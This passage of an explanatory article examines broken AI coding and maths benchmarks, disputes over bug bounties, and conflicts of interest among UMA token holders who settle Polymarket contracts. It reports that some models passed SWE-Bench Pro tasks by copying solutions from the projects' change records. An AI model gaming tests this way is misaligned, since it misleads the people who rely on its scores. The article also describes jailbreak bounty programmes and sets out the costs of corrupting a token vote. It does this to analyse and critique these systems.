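Someone objected a day later. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked what the task asked for. One set of tests required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied tests written for a buggy version of the project, in which the "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of".

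Pro nevertheless became widely used. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track Pro on its public dashboard because developers were moving away from Verified. In May 2026 Datacurve, which was launching a competing test, said Pro's automated graders had been wrong in roughly a third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. That figure may be too high, because Datacurve's detailed results are usually given as 24 per cent of correct solutions rejected and 8.5 per cent of incorrect ones accepted, which would put the overall error rate between those two numbers.

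OpenAI then audited Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 of them broken, while AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

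By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks (66 per cent) were sound, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

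OpenAI's audit does not connect these faults with Meta's stake in Scale. They arose mostly because Scale had taken tasks and tests from software projects whose developers never meant them as an exam. Publishing the tasks made it easier for models to memorise or copy solutions, but it also let an outsider find serious errors without Scale's permission. FrontierMath's secrecy protected better against memorisation but left few people able to notice a wrong answer.

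### New versions and old scores

Early access, control over disclosure and plain error are separate problems, though people often discuss them together because FrontierMath had all three. A developer can exploit early access even if the test has no errors. A hold-out set helps with early access but doesn't fix wrong answers, which can be common even in a test no contestant has seen. If the hold-out answers are themselves wrong, the set may even make an honest developer look suspicious.

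Preventing secrecy about a sponsor calls for different contract terms. When xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent on FrontierMath's Tier 4, partly because technical faults affected eight of the 48 problems and Epoch generally marked those as wrong. xAI's payment evidently did not get it a flattering score. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but Epoch now discloses this on the benchmark's page.

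A corrected test needs a new version number so that readers don't compare a score from 2025 with one from version 2. Re-running older models on the corrected problems makes a fair comparison possible again, and Epoch has done this for some notable models.

An error log lets outsiders see who gained from a correction. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems and named the models whose scores changed. For one problem, it re-graded existing answers. For the other, it had to re-run models, and it re-ran only those that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4. Every model that gained came from OpenAI, the benchmark's funder, and GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit on both problems, worth about four percentage points. OpenAI's models may simply have been the strongest at the time, and Epoch's log gives no reason to suspect favouritism. The log also shows how Epoch chose which models to re-run. Arena's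 changelog gives less information about its recalculated agent scores.

Re-scoring is rarely complete. When Epoch let models process ten times as much text per FrontierMath problem in November 2025, it re-ran only recent, high-performing models. In February 2026 it upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly although the tasks had not changed. Operators also can't re-run models that developers no longer make available. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that doesn't rely on a stored answer because it asks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

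### Open bets and past decisions

Version 2 was released 18 days before the deadline of a Polymarket contract on FrontierMath. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026) offered bets on whether a GPT model would reach 60 or 70 per cent on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch's leaderboard. In mid-May the best GPT model stood at 52.4 per cent, and traders put the chance of reaching 60 per cent at 66 per cent and the chance of reaching 70 per cent at 25 per cent. The terms did not specify a version of the problems, so the correction could push a score past the threshold without any improvement in the models, and traders who had bet on "No" would lose money. The timing of Epoch's updates also mattered, because it published version 2 scores for some models first and left the GPT Pro models, which included the leader, for later.

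Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had asked forecasters to predict the highest scores on four benchmarks before September 2026. *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* shows results for three and marks FrontierMath Tier 4 as "Annulled", so forecasts on it do not count. Metaculus gives no reason there, but the change of version is a plausible one. Annulment would at least avoid rewarding people for guessing how many answers were wrong.

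Two questions on Manifold, where people bet with play money, already had rules covering a change to the benchmark, but the rules were opposite. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* accepts an updated version if it is of "comparable difficulty", and names a person to make the final ruling. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* counts only the "original" benchmark. If that means version 1, the answer might be "No" simply because too many of the stored answers are wrong. The same models have a much better chance if corrected problems still count as the original. One automated trader had bet on "No" partly because Epoch, assuming an error rate of 10 per cent, had estimated that current models would level off at around 70 per cent.

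Some forecasts had already been settled. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath with a result of 40.7 per cent, so the forecast looked almost exactly right. On corrected problems, the same models would presumably have scored higher, and the forecast would have looked too cautious. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88 per cent and the result was 80.9 per cent. But if no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest possible honest score was about 84 per cent, which is below the median forecast.

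A developer cannot undo a model's release the way an operator can refund a bet or annul a question. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, and a company that relies on the score may wrongly conclude that the model falls below a risk threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in its audit of Pro that flawed tests can distort the safety case for a model. By the time the score is corrected, people may have been using the model for months.

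## Who decides whether a bounty has been earned, and can the reward be cut afterwards?

The company that runs a bounty programme usually both judges the reports and pays the rewards, so it saves money when it rejects a valid report, whereas Epoch AI saved none when FrontierMath's grader marked a correct answer wrong. Software companies have run bounty programmes for about thirty years, and AI developers have adopted them to find flaws in how their models behave. Most of what is known about reward disputes comes from software.

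### From report to payment

A finder first writes a report describing the flaw and how to reproduce it. Many companies receive these reports through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes and handles payments. The report then goes through triage, a first sorting by validity, novelty and severity. HackerOne's staff do this for companies that buy the service, and other companies do it themselves.

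Triage teams reject most reports, often for good reason. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since December 2017, or 19 per cent, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. The rest included duplicates, false alarms and flaws outside the programme's scope. One recent report of an invented flaw was so convincing that Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it.

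AI has made such reports easy to write, so people who report real flaws wait longer. One well-known researcher waited 12 days for a human reply in April 2026, according to World of Bug Bounty (2026). HackerOne used to treat all reports alike but has begun sending serious ones from established researchers to a human within hours, so a newcomer who reports an equally serious flaw may wait longer.

The company uses a duplicate check to determine who found a flaw first. The finder usually can't see earlier reports or the company's internal list of known flaws, so has to take the company's word for the result. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, says in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) that it wants to reward new research rather than "results already captured by internal processes". It makes sense not to pay for flaws it already knows about, but only Mozilla can see what its processes had caught.

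The reward depends on the flaw's severity. GitHub now pays $2,000 for a medium flaw and $5,000 for a high one in its public programme, so a disagreement over which rating applies is worth $3,000. HackerOne publishes standards for these decisions but lets companies opt out of them or write exceptions that override them. The top advertised reward is a poor guide to what finders earn. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025 and paid $59,400 for 52 reports, an average of about $1,140.

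The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled programme for open-source software that HackerOne runs, divides these decisions differently:

| Step | Company's own programme on HackerOne | Internet Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | The company or HackerOne's triage staff | The project's volunteer maintainers |
| Who found it first? | The company or HackerOne's triage staff | The maintainers |
| How severe is it? | The company, often with advice from triage staff | The maintainers' published security notice |
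| How much is it worth? | The company | Sponsors, whose contributions HackerOne adds up |
| Who pays? | The company | Sponsors, through HackerOne |
| Who hears a complaint? | The company, then HackerOne as mediator | HackerOne, which also runs the programme |

### A sale after delivery

A finder has to describe a flaw in enough detail to prove that it exists, so the company gets what it would be paying for before it decides whether to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

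According to TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, published in late 2022, security researcher Patrick Martin said he told BMW's programme on HackerOne that login details were exposed in plain text. He said he received neither a response nor a reward for ten months, although somebody had quietly fixed the flaw.

A finder can threaten to publish, but that is risky too. Another researcher, John Jackson, said Ford had fixed a flaw he reported and then ignored his requests to disclose it. He said HackerOne broke its own 180-day disclosure policy and banned him from Ford's programme.

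Companies have a reason to pay fairly, since skilled researchers can take their work elsewhere. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* makes this argument to its customers. The incentive is strongest for a company that needs the same researchers to come back, and it protects famous researchers better than unknown ones. Tommy DeVoss, who has earned more than $2 million on HackerOne, told TechTarget that his problems generally get solved "because of who I am".

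### What HackerOne's mediation can do

A finder who disagrees with a ruling can ask HackerOne to mediate. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the finder needs a "signal" (HackerOne's measure of a researcher's record) above zero, and the report can't have been closed for more than three months. A request triggers an email asking the company to try to settle the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the report and decides how far to press the complaint.

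HackerOne can press a company to pay a bounty, but it generally can't order it to. An older version of its help page, which survives in an unofficial copy, said HackerOne could not "override a security team's assessment". Its current guide for customers refers to "recommendations". GitLab, a code-sharing site, says its support staff cannot overturn a triage decision and directs complainants to HackerOne's mediation. HackerOne can then take the complaint back to GitLab's security team. Immunefi, a rival platform for cryptocurrency projects, describes itself in *Mediation* as an impartial third party, but it too only suggests a payout.

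Several researchers told TechTarget that HackerOne's mediation was slow and favoured the companies. DeVoss called it "worthless" and said he had stopped using it three or four years earlier because it never produced a result. Jackson argued that HackerOne would not risk losing a client by siding with a researcher. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, doubted that any platform would stand up to its customers and thought it "kind of misleading" to call the process mediation.

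Chris Evans, then HackerOne's chief hacking officer, answered that HackerOne had ruled for the finder in 74 per cent of valid mediation requests that year, the same rate as in 2021. The figure suggests that finders who get a hearing often get something. But HackerOne decided which requests were valid, and it counted a case as a success if the outcome met industry standards, which include paying within a reasonable time. The figure also excludes people like DeVoss who had given up on mediation.

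The way HackerOne earns its money also affects its incentives. Moussouris criticised its 20 per cent commission on bounties as a "perverse incentive" to push prices up. Evans said HackerOne had stopped offering that model to new customers years before and now charged almost everyone a subscription. The commission at least gave HackerOne a reason to want finders paid. Under a subscription, it earns the same whether a company accepts or rejects a report, but loses income if the company leaves.

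HackerOne can also pay a finder itself, through its Make It Right fund. HackerOne's *Making Things Right* describes the fund as a remedy for finders whom a customer has treated unfairly. The fund had paid $38,650 in 2022 by the time Evans spoke to TechTarget. It lets HackerOne compensate a finder without confronting a customer, but HackerOne alone decides who gets the money. HackerOne has since published further advice on good practice in its *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, which has "no enforcement mechanism".

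### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty began in 2013 and has paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It rewards people who find flaws in open-source software that much of the internet depends on. The volunteers who maintain this software could seldom afford to pay the rewards themselves. Companies contribute the money, and 80 per cent goes to the finder and 20 per cent to the project.

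The programme's policy, which HackerOne (2026) keeps online in dated versions, requires a finder to report the flaw to the maintainers first. The finder can claim a reward only after the maintainers have fixed the flaw and published a security notice with a severity rating and the finder's name. This leaves little to dispute about whether the flaw was real or who found it, but it also means that the finder's work is done and the flaw is public before the finder can ask for the money.

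In 2025 Jakub Ciolek reported two flaws in Argo CD, a tool for deploying software. The Argo Rollouts security policy advertised the Internet Bug Bounty's rewards for Argo's four main projects. The maintainers fixed both flaws, but Ciolek waited months for about $8,500. Under HackerOne's policy, meetings to issue rewards were to be held weekly in 2021 and 2023 and monthly from April 2025, so his wait was long even by the monthly schedule.

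On 27 March 2026 HackerOne stopped taking new claims. It said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and that it wanted to reconsider the programme's incentives. It promised that active claims would go through the normal review and payment process "without disruption". As worded, this promise did not cover people who had reported a flaw but were still waiting for a fix, because they could not yet have filed a claim. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, had relied on the programme since 2016 and had no budget of its own. It announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would still accept reports but no longer pay for them.

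The programme's rewards also fell by more than 75 per cent in 2026. The reward for a medium-severity flaw dropped from $1,843 to $297, a cut of 84 per cent. HackerOne applied the lower rates to at least one flaw reported months earlier. It defended the cut by saying the programme's terms allowed it to adjust rewards.

The way HackerOne sets rewards gives this defence some support. Each sponsor chooses how much to contribute for each severity level, and HackerOne adds up these private amounts to set the public rewards. If ten companies each offer $180 for a medium flaw, the reward is $1,800. If eight of them leave, it falls to $360. HackerOne's *Supply Chain Bounty Table*, which uses the programme's new name, says sponsors may change their amounts or withdraw at any time.

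But that page is addressed to sponsors. No version of the policy for finders from September 2021 to the pause mentions that rewards can change or which date determines the amount. A finder could reasonably expect the rate on the day of the report, while a sponsor might expect to pay the rate in force when HackerOne approves the claim. An undated slide deck from the programme's pilot told sponsors they could adjust their contributions "for future bounties". HackerOne did not explain whether that meant bounties for flaws not yet reported or any bounties not yet paid.

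HackerOne was probably entitled to lower its prices for new work, but its case for applying the lower prices to old reports is much weaker, at least on the terms it showed to finders. The funding method made this problem likely. Prices depended on sponsors' current contributions, with no money set aside for earlier finders if sponsors withdrew, so someone would have had to cover the difference to pay those finders the old prices.

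### GitHub's new prices

GitHub also cut its rewards in 2026, but it promised the old rates for every report filed before the new ones took effect, however long the report took to assess. On 22 July it announced that from 27 July a critical flaw in its public programme would earn a fixed $10,000. The old rate was $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

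The finder therefore knew which reward applied before reporting the flaw. Five days' notice was short for anyone halfway through a long investigation, but they could still report what they had or stop work. GitHub could keep the promise more easily than the Internet Bug Bounty could, because it pays from its own budget and its queue, although growing, was finite.

The change also gave GitHub's severity ratings more influence over what researchers earn. It created an invitation-only programme that pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, three times the public rate. A researcher can qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub rates the findings, so if it marks a critical flaw as high, the finder loses $5,000 and may also fail to qualify for the higher rates.

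Other programmes have changed quickly under the same pressure. The web publishing project TYPO3 said in May 2026 that it would keep paying for flaws in its core software, but in September it ended its public programme with immediate effect because the year's budget had run out. Intel dropped cash rewards that month (Cimpanu, 2026, *Intel ends paid bug bounties*). In October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Later that month Google partly reversed earlier cuts to its Chrome bug rewards and quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*).

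Bounty operators struggle with valid reports as well as invalid ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-written reports. He later wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he was spending almost all his days on reported security flaws, many of them in long and detailed reports. A programme that promised a fixed price for every valid flaw could now run out of money because too many reports are valid. That risk is a strong reason to lower prices for future reports or stop accepting new ones, but it doesn't justify paying less for a flaw that someone has already reported.

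### Bounties on AI behaviour

AI developers also pay people to find ways past the safeguards on their models. Judging whether an attack has earned a bounty is harder here than in ordinary software security. An engineer can usually repeat an attack on a program and see whether it works, but an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, and someone has to decide how much harmful detail an answer must contain for the attack to count as successful.

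OpenAI kept the decision about whether a bounty had been earned for itself in a programme it announced for GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single method that worked on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. It might also pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

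The secrecy is easy to justify, since a published method could help someone cause harm. But it also removes the finder's main source of pressure on the company. A software researcher can publish a flaw once the company has fixed it and let others judge whether the company paid fairly. A participant in OpenAI's programme couldn't show the evidence to outsiders, and would have had trouble checking whether someone else had been first.

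In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 through HackerOne for a "verified" method of getting past an unreleased safeguard on many questions. Neither company's announcement described a way to appeal to an outside judge. HackerOne's mediators might take up a complaint against Anthropic, but their powers would be as limited as in any other dispute.

An earlier public challenge shows how much room for judgement these prizes leave. In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past its safeguards on eight questions. Four participants succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged that one had found a universal method (one that worked on every question) and that another's method was borderline. Anthropic evidently chose to be generous, but a stricter judge could have used the same uncertainty to withhold a prize.

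*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 that tried a more formal way of judging reports. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. To earn a bounty, they had to show that OLMo's public documentation needed to change to make clear the model's purpose, capabilities or risks. A dedicated panel ruled on the reports and on the changes to the documentation.

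This gave the judges a written standard to compare the model with, which is easier to apply consistently than a general question about whether an answer is harmful. It also let a finder win by showing that the developer had described its model wrongly, even without breaking through a safeguard. But the panel was made up of representatives of OLMo's own safety programme, so the judges were separate from the rest of the developer's work but not independent of the developer.

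*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system, with standard forms for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer it may affect. A shared system could help settle who reported a flaw first, because the finder would have a dated record outside the developer's control. The proposal is mainly meant to get flaws disclosed and fixed, and developers would still decide what a report is worth.

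An independent adjudicator could rule on a bounty without making dangerous findings public. The adjudicator could sign the same confidentiality agreement as the finder, examine the same prompts and answers, and publish only the ruling. The developer would need to agree in advance to accept that ruling and pay the reward in force on the day the finding was reported. Even then, the finder might not be paid if the prize's sponsor collapsed.

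## What happens when the people who vote on a result have bets on it?

A company that runs its own bounty programme saves money when it rejects a report. Polymarket avoids that conflict by leaving disputed rulings to holders of UMA's crypto token, who don't have to pay the winners. But a token holder can bet on a contract and then vote on its outcome, and in May 2026 two news organisations found that many had done so.

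### From a proposal to a vote

Most contracts never reach a vote, because nobody disputes the proposed outcome within two hours. Anyone who proposes a wrong outcome loses the bond they posted. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 per cent of its contracts had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months. But the number of votes is growing. There were 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026).

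If traders dispute two proposals in a row, UMA's token holders first spend 24 to 48 hours debating the evidence on the chat platform Discord. They then have 24 hours to submit their votes in scrambled form and another 24 to reveal them, according to UMA. To vote, holders must stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's voting system, and each staked token carries one vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires votes from at least 5 million tokens, and 65 per cent of all staked tokens must back the same answer. If a vote misses either threshold, it moves to another round, and after four failed rounds it can be deleted.

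A voter who backs the losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1 per cent of their stake to those who backed the winning one. UMA set this penalty when it launched the system in 2023 and can change it. At that rate, someone who missed all 354 votes in March would have lost about 30 per cent of their stake, so voters have a strong reason to vote on everything, including questions they know little about.

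### Voting with the crowd

UMA's software can't check what happened in the world, so it treats any answer that differs from the winning one as wrong. This means a voter can gain by joining a false majority.

Suppose holders have staked 24 million tokens, and those with 80 per cent of the staked tokens will vote "Yes" when the truth is "No". A voter with 100,000 tokens would lose 100 of them by voting "No", but would receive about 25 from the losing side by voting "Yes". Voting honestly therefore costs about 125 tokens, or $64 at May's price of 51 cents each.

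The design relies on each voter expecting the others to tell the truth. When the facts are plain, the true answer is the easiest for voters to agree on without consulting each other. But when a contract's wording is unclear, they may look instead to what a large holder or Polymarket has said. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* argues that the system in practice rewards following the largest bloc.

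Devor describes a case in which voters had signals from both a large holder and Polymarket. Traders had bet about $12 million on whether President Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March a holder with roughly 10 per cent of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the market's implied probability rose as high as 96.5 per cent without any new news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract settled as "No".

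### The price of a false ruling

A token vote is secure only if corrupting it costs more than the attacker would gain. Nethermind's *UMA Protocol* compares the price of 51 per cent of UMA's tokens with the profit from corrupting the contracts that depend on them. In May 2026 all the tokens in circulation were worth about $46 million, so 51 per cent would have cost about $23.5 million if the price had stayed the same.

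Only staked tokens count in a vote, however, and an attacker needs 65 per cent of those. A proposal on Goverland, a site where holders vote on changes to crypto projects, gives UMA's staking rewards as 0.155 tokens a second and the annual return as 20 per cent. Together, these figures imply that holders had staked about 24.4 million tokens. That fits with UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, which puts the average vote before the 2023 upgrade at 18 to 20 million tokens. At 51 cents each, the cost of an attack would be:

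| Aim | Buying tokens that others have staked | Buying unstaked tokens and staking them |
|---|---|---|
| Force a false ruling (65 per cent of the stake) | 15.9 million tokens, $8.1 million | 45.3 million tokens, $23.1 million |
| Block a true ruling (just over 35 per cent) | 8.5 million tokens, $4.4 million | 13.1 million tokens, $6.7 million |

Purchases on this scale would push the price up, since only about 90 million tokens are in circulation.

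Traders had staked far larger sums on some of the questions that UMA decides. By 15 June 2026, trading on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal had passed $345 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). But an attacker couldn't have won anything like $345 million. Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, and this figure covers several contracts with different deadlines. The possible profit depends on how many shares in the false outcome the attacker holds. Suppose the attacker buys N of these shares at an average price of p dollars, spends K dollars on tokens, and loses a fraction f of that money when the token's price falls afterwards. The attack pays if

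N × (1 − p) > K × f

If the attacker spends $8.1 million on tokens that become worthless, and shares in the false outcome cost 10 cents each, the attacker needs 9 million shares, costing $900,000, to break even. If the tokens lose only half their value, 4.5 million shares are enough. Either position is conceivable in a very large contract, although the attacker would have to find sellers and would lose the money spent on shares if the vote went the other way.

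Someone who already owns 10 per cent of the stake has about $1.25 million at risk in UMA, but the penalty for one losing vote is only 0.1 per cent of that, or about $1,250. Polymarket told Barron's that the penalties create "strong financial disincentives" regardless of any bets a voter holds. But a bet of a few thousand dollars could outweigh a penalty of that size.

The token's price is a better deterrent, because a 1 per cent fall would cost the same holder $12,500. But the price will fall only if the public recognises a ruling as false, which is least likely when the wording was ambiguous. Small contracts need protection too. Nobody would spend millions on tokens to win a bet on Arena's score with $89,000 of trading, but someone who already holds many tokens could vote dishonestly on it at very little cost.

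### A bribe that costs nothing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) that a briber might be able to corrupt this kind of vote without paying anyone. In the simplest version, each voter earns a reward P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. The briber promises P plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

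| | Most others vote truthfully | Most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | P | 0 |
| Vote falsely | P + ε, from the briber | P |

Voting falsely pays more in both columns. If all the voters vote falsely for that reason, the false answer wins, they collect their normal rewards, and the briber owes nothing. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, and could lock that money in an automatic contract on the blockchain.

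UMA's low penalties would make such a promise cheap. A voter on the losing side loses 0.1 per cent of their stake and misses out on a smaller amount, the share of penalties they would have received for being on the winning side. A promise of 0.2 per cent of stake would more than cover both, and would total only about $25,000 even if it applied to every staked token.

UMA's supporters reply that voters can't check whether others are keeping to a pact while the votes are secret, an argument that appears in Stocktwits' *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*. Secrecy makes it harder for voters to coordinate, but it lasts only until they reveal their votes, and a briber can wait until then to pay. Bigger obstacles to bribery are that many voters own tokens whose value depends on honest rulings and that a public offer of bribes would alert everyone else. UMA also has an emergency procedure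 that can bypass a vote. Devor found voters with bets of their own, a simpler problem because nobody has to organise it.

### What the voting records show

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, used blockchain records to compare UMA votes with Polymarket bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters were linked to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

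Barron's found conflicts much more often. In a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA's voters had settled, 36 (72 per cent) involved voters who had open bets on the result. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between that figure and the other analysis's 20 per cent, so the two must have differed in which disputes they covered or how they linked voters to bets. Both may have missed people who bet and vote from wallets with no visible connection.

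In all 36 cases the voters backed the outcome that would pay them. Honest voters with bets would often do the same, because people usually bet on what they believe. Knowing when they bought their shares would tell us more. Trading continues during the vote, so a large holder could buy "Yes" shares, announce a "Yes" vote and sell when the price jumps. The holder would profit even if the contract later settled as "No".

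Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that these votes had not changed any outcome. But if smaller holders copy a large holder's vote to avoid a penalty, subtracting only the large holder's tokens from the total understates its influence.

One voter, known as "Scout", admitted to regularly voting on contracts he had bet on. He defended this to the Journal by saying that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks, a group in the UMA community, had removed Scout, a prominent member, over allegations of market manipulation.

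Voters with bets may be better informed. Someone has to read the contract, follow the news and weigh conflicting reports, and a person with money at stake is more likely to do that work. But this knowledge doesn't help the losing side if the voter uses it to justify a profitable ruling. Polymarket could instead pay knowledgeable people to rule and forbid them to trade. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that language models, which have no bets, agreed with up to 89.58 per cent of UMA's rulings in tests.

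### The Ukraine minerals deal

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract, with about $7 million of trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. The US and Ukrainian governments said on 11 March that they intended to conclude a deal as soon as possible, but they didn't sign one until 30 April. UMA's voters still ruled "Yes". Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its own clarification, but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure. It had given refunds after at least one other vote, when it said UMA "got this resolution wrong".

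The wording left some room for argument, since agreeing to a deal can mean less than signing it. But Polymarket had already clarified the terms, so an honest misreading is harder to believe here than in the two later disputes. Critics alleged that a single holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. That holder could not have reached 65 per cent alone, so many others must have voted the same way, because they agreed, expected "Yes" to win or had bet on it. The size of the holder's vote doesn't show whether the holder had a bet.

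### Strategy's sale of 32 bitcoin

On 1 June 2026 Strategy, a company known for buying and holding bitcoin, disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May, and people who held "Yes" shares thought they had won.

Later on 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the contract: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two days later, 98.6 per cent of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 on "Yes" shares, some bought on 1 June while Polymarket still allowed trading. Another had spent around $35,000 on 49,696 shares that would each have paid $1 after a "Yes" ruling.

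The disagreement is about whether the sale itself or public confirmation of it had to happen by the deadline. "Yes" was correct under the first reading and "No" under the second. A rule requiring confirmation by the deadline can make sense because it lets a contract settle promptly, but traders need to know about it before they bet. Polymarket's policy forbids clarifications that change a question's basic intent. People who had read the contract as being about the sale saw this clarification as a retroactive change of that kind.

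The lopsided vote gives little reason to suspect self-dealing by token holders. Polymarket held the decisive power in this dispute because it wrote the clarification telling voters how to read the contract, and anyone who rejected that reading could expect a penalty. Before the vote ended, one trader argued that UMA's voters would have to ratify the outcome even if they found it ridiculous.

Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) reports their claim that the contract named Strategy's filing as its settlement source. If it did, Polymarket's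 clarification ruled out the evidence specified in its own contract.

### The Iran peace deal

Two weeks after complaints began about the Strategy vote, token holders faced a much larger dispute over a Polymarket contract on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June 2026. The agreement had to signal a "lasting end to hostilities", as quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding, and UMA's voters ruled that it qualified.

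The memorandum's text supports both sides. According to CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, it declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Critics added that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline. But the rules also accepted clear public confirmation by both governments, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed that the memorandum was final. On 17 June Trump said that the United States would go back to bombing Iran if he didn't like it. This cast doubt on whether the peace was permanent, but he too spoke after the deadline.

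Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that seven holders had 50.3 per cent of the voting power and had all voted "Yes". He concluded that they had decided a dispute worth about a quarter of a billion dollars. But more than 99 per cent of all votes were for "Yes", so about 98 per cent of everyone else's votes must have been too. The seven could have prevented a ruling by abstaining, and others may have followed their lead, but they did not overrule a majority of the other voters.

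Some wallets that voted also appear to have held bets on the contract. That is a good reason to examine those wallets, but it doesn't show that the ruling was wrong, since an impartial panel could have read the memorandum the same way. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that users who lost money have threatened to sue. A court might find the contract's terms easier to judge than the voters' motives.

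### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

UMA now lets only approved parties propose an outcome, the first step in resolving a Polymarket market, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Polymarket's help page still says that anyone can propose one. The change should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it doesn't affect who votes after a dispute.

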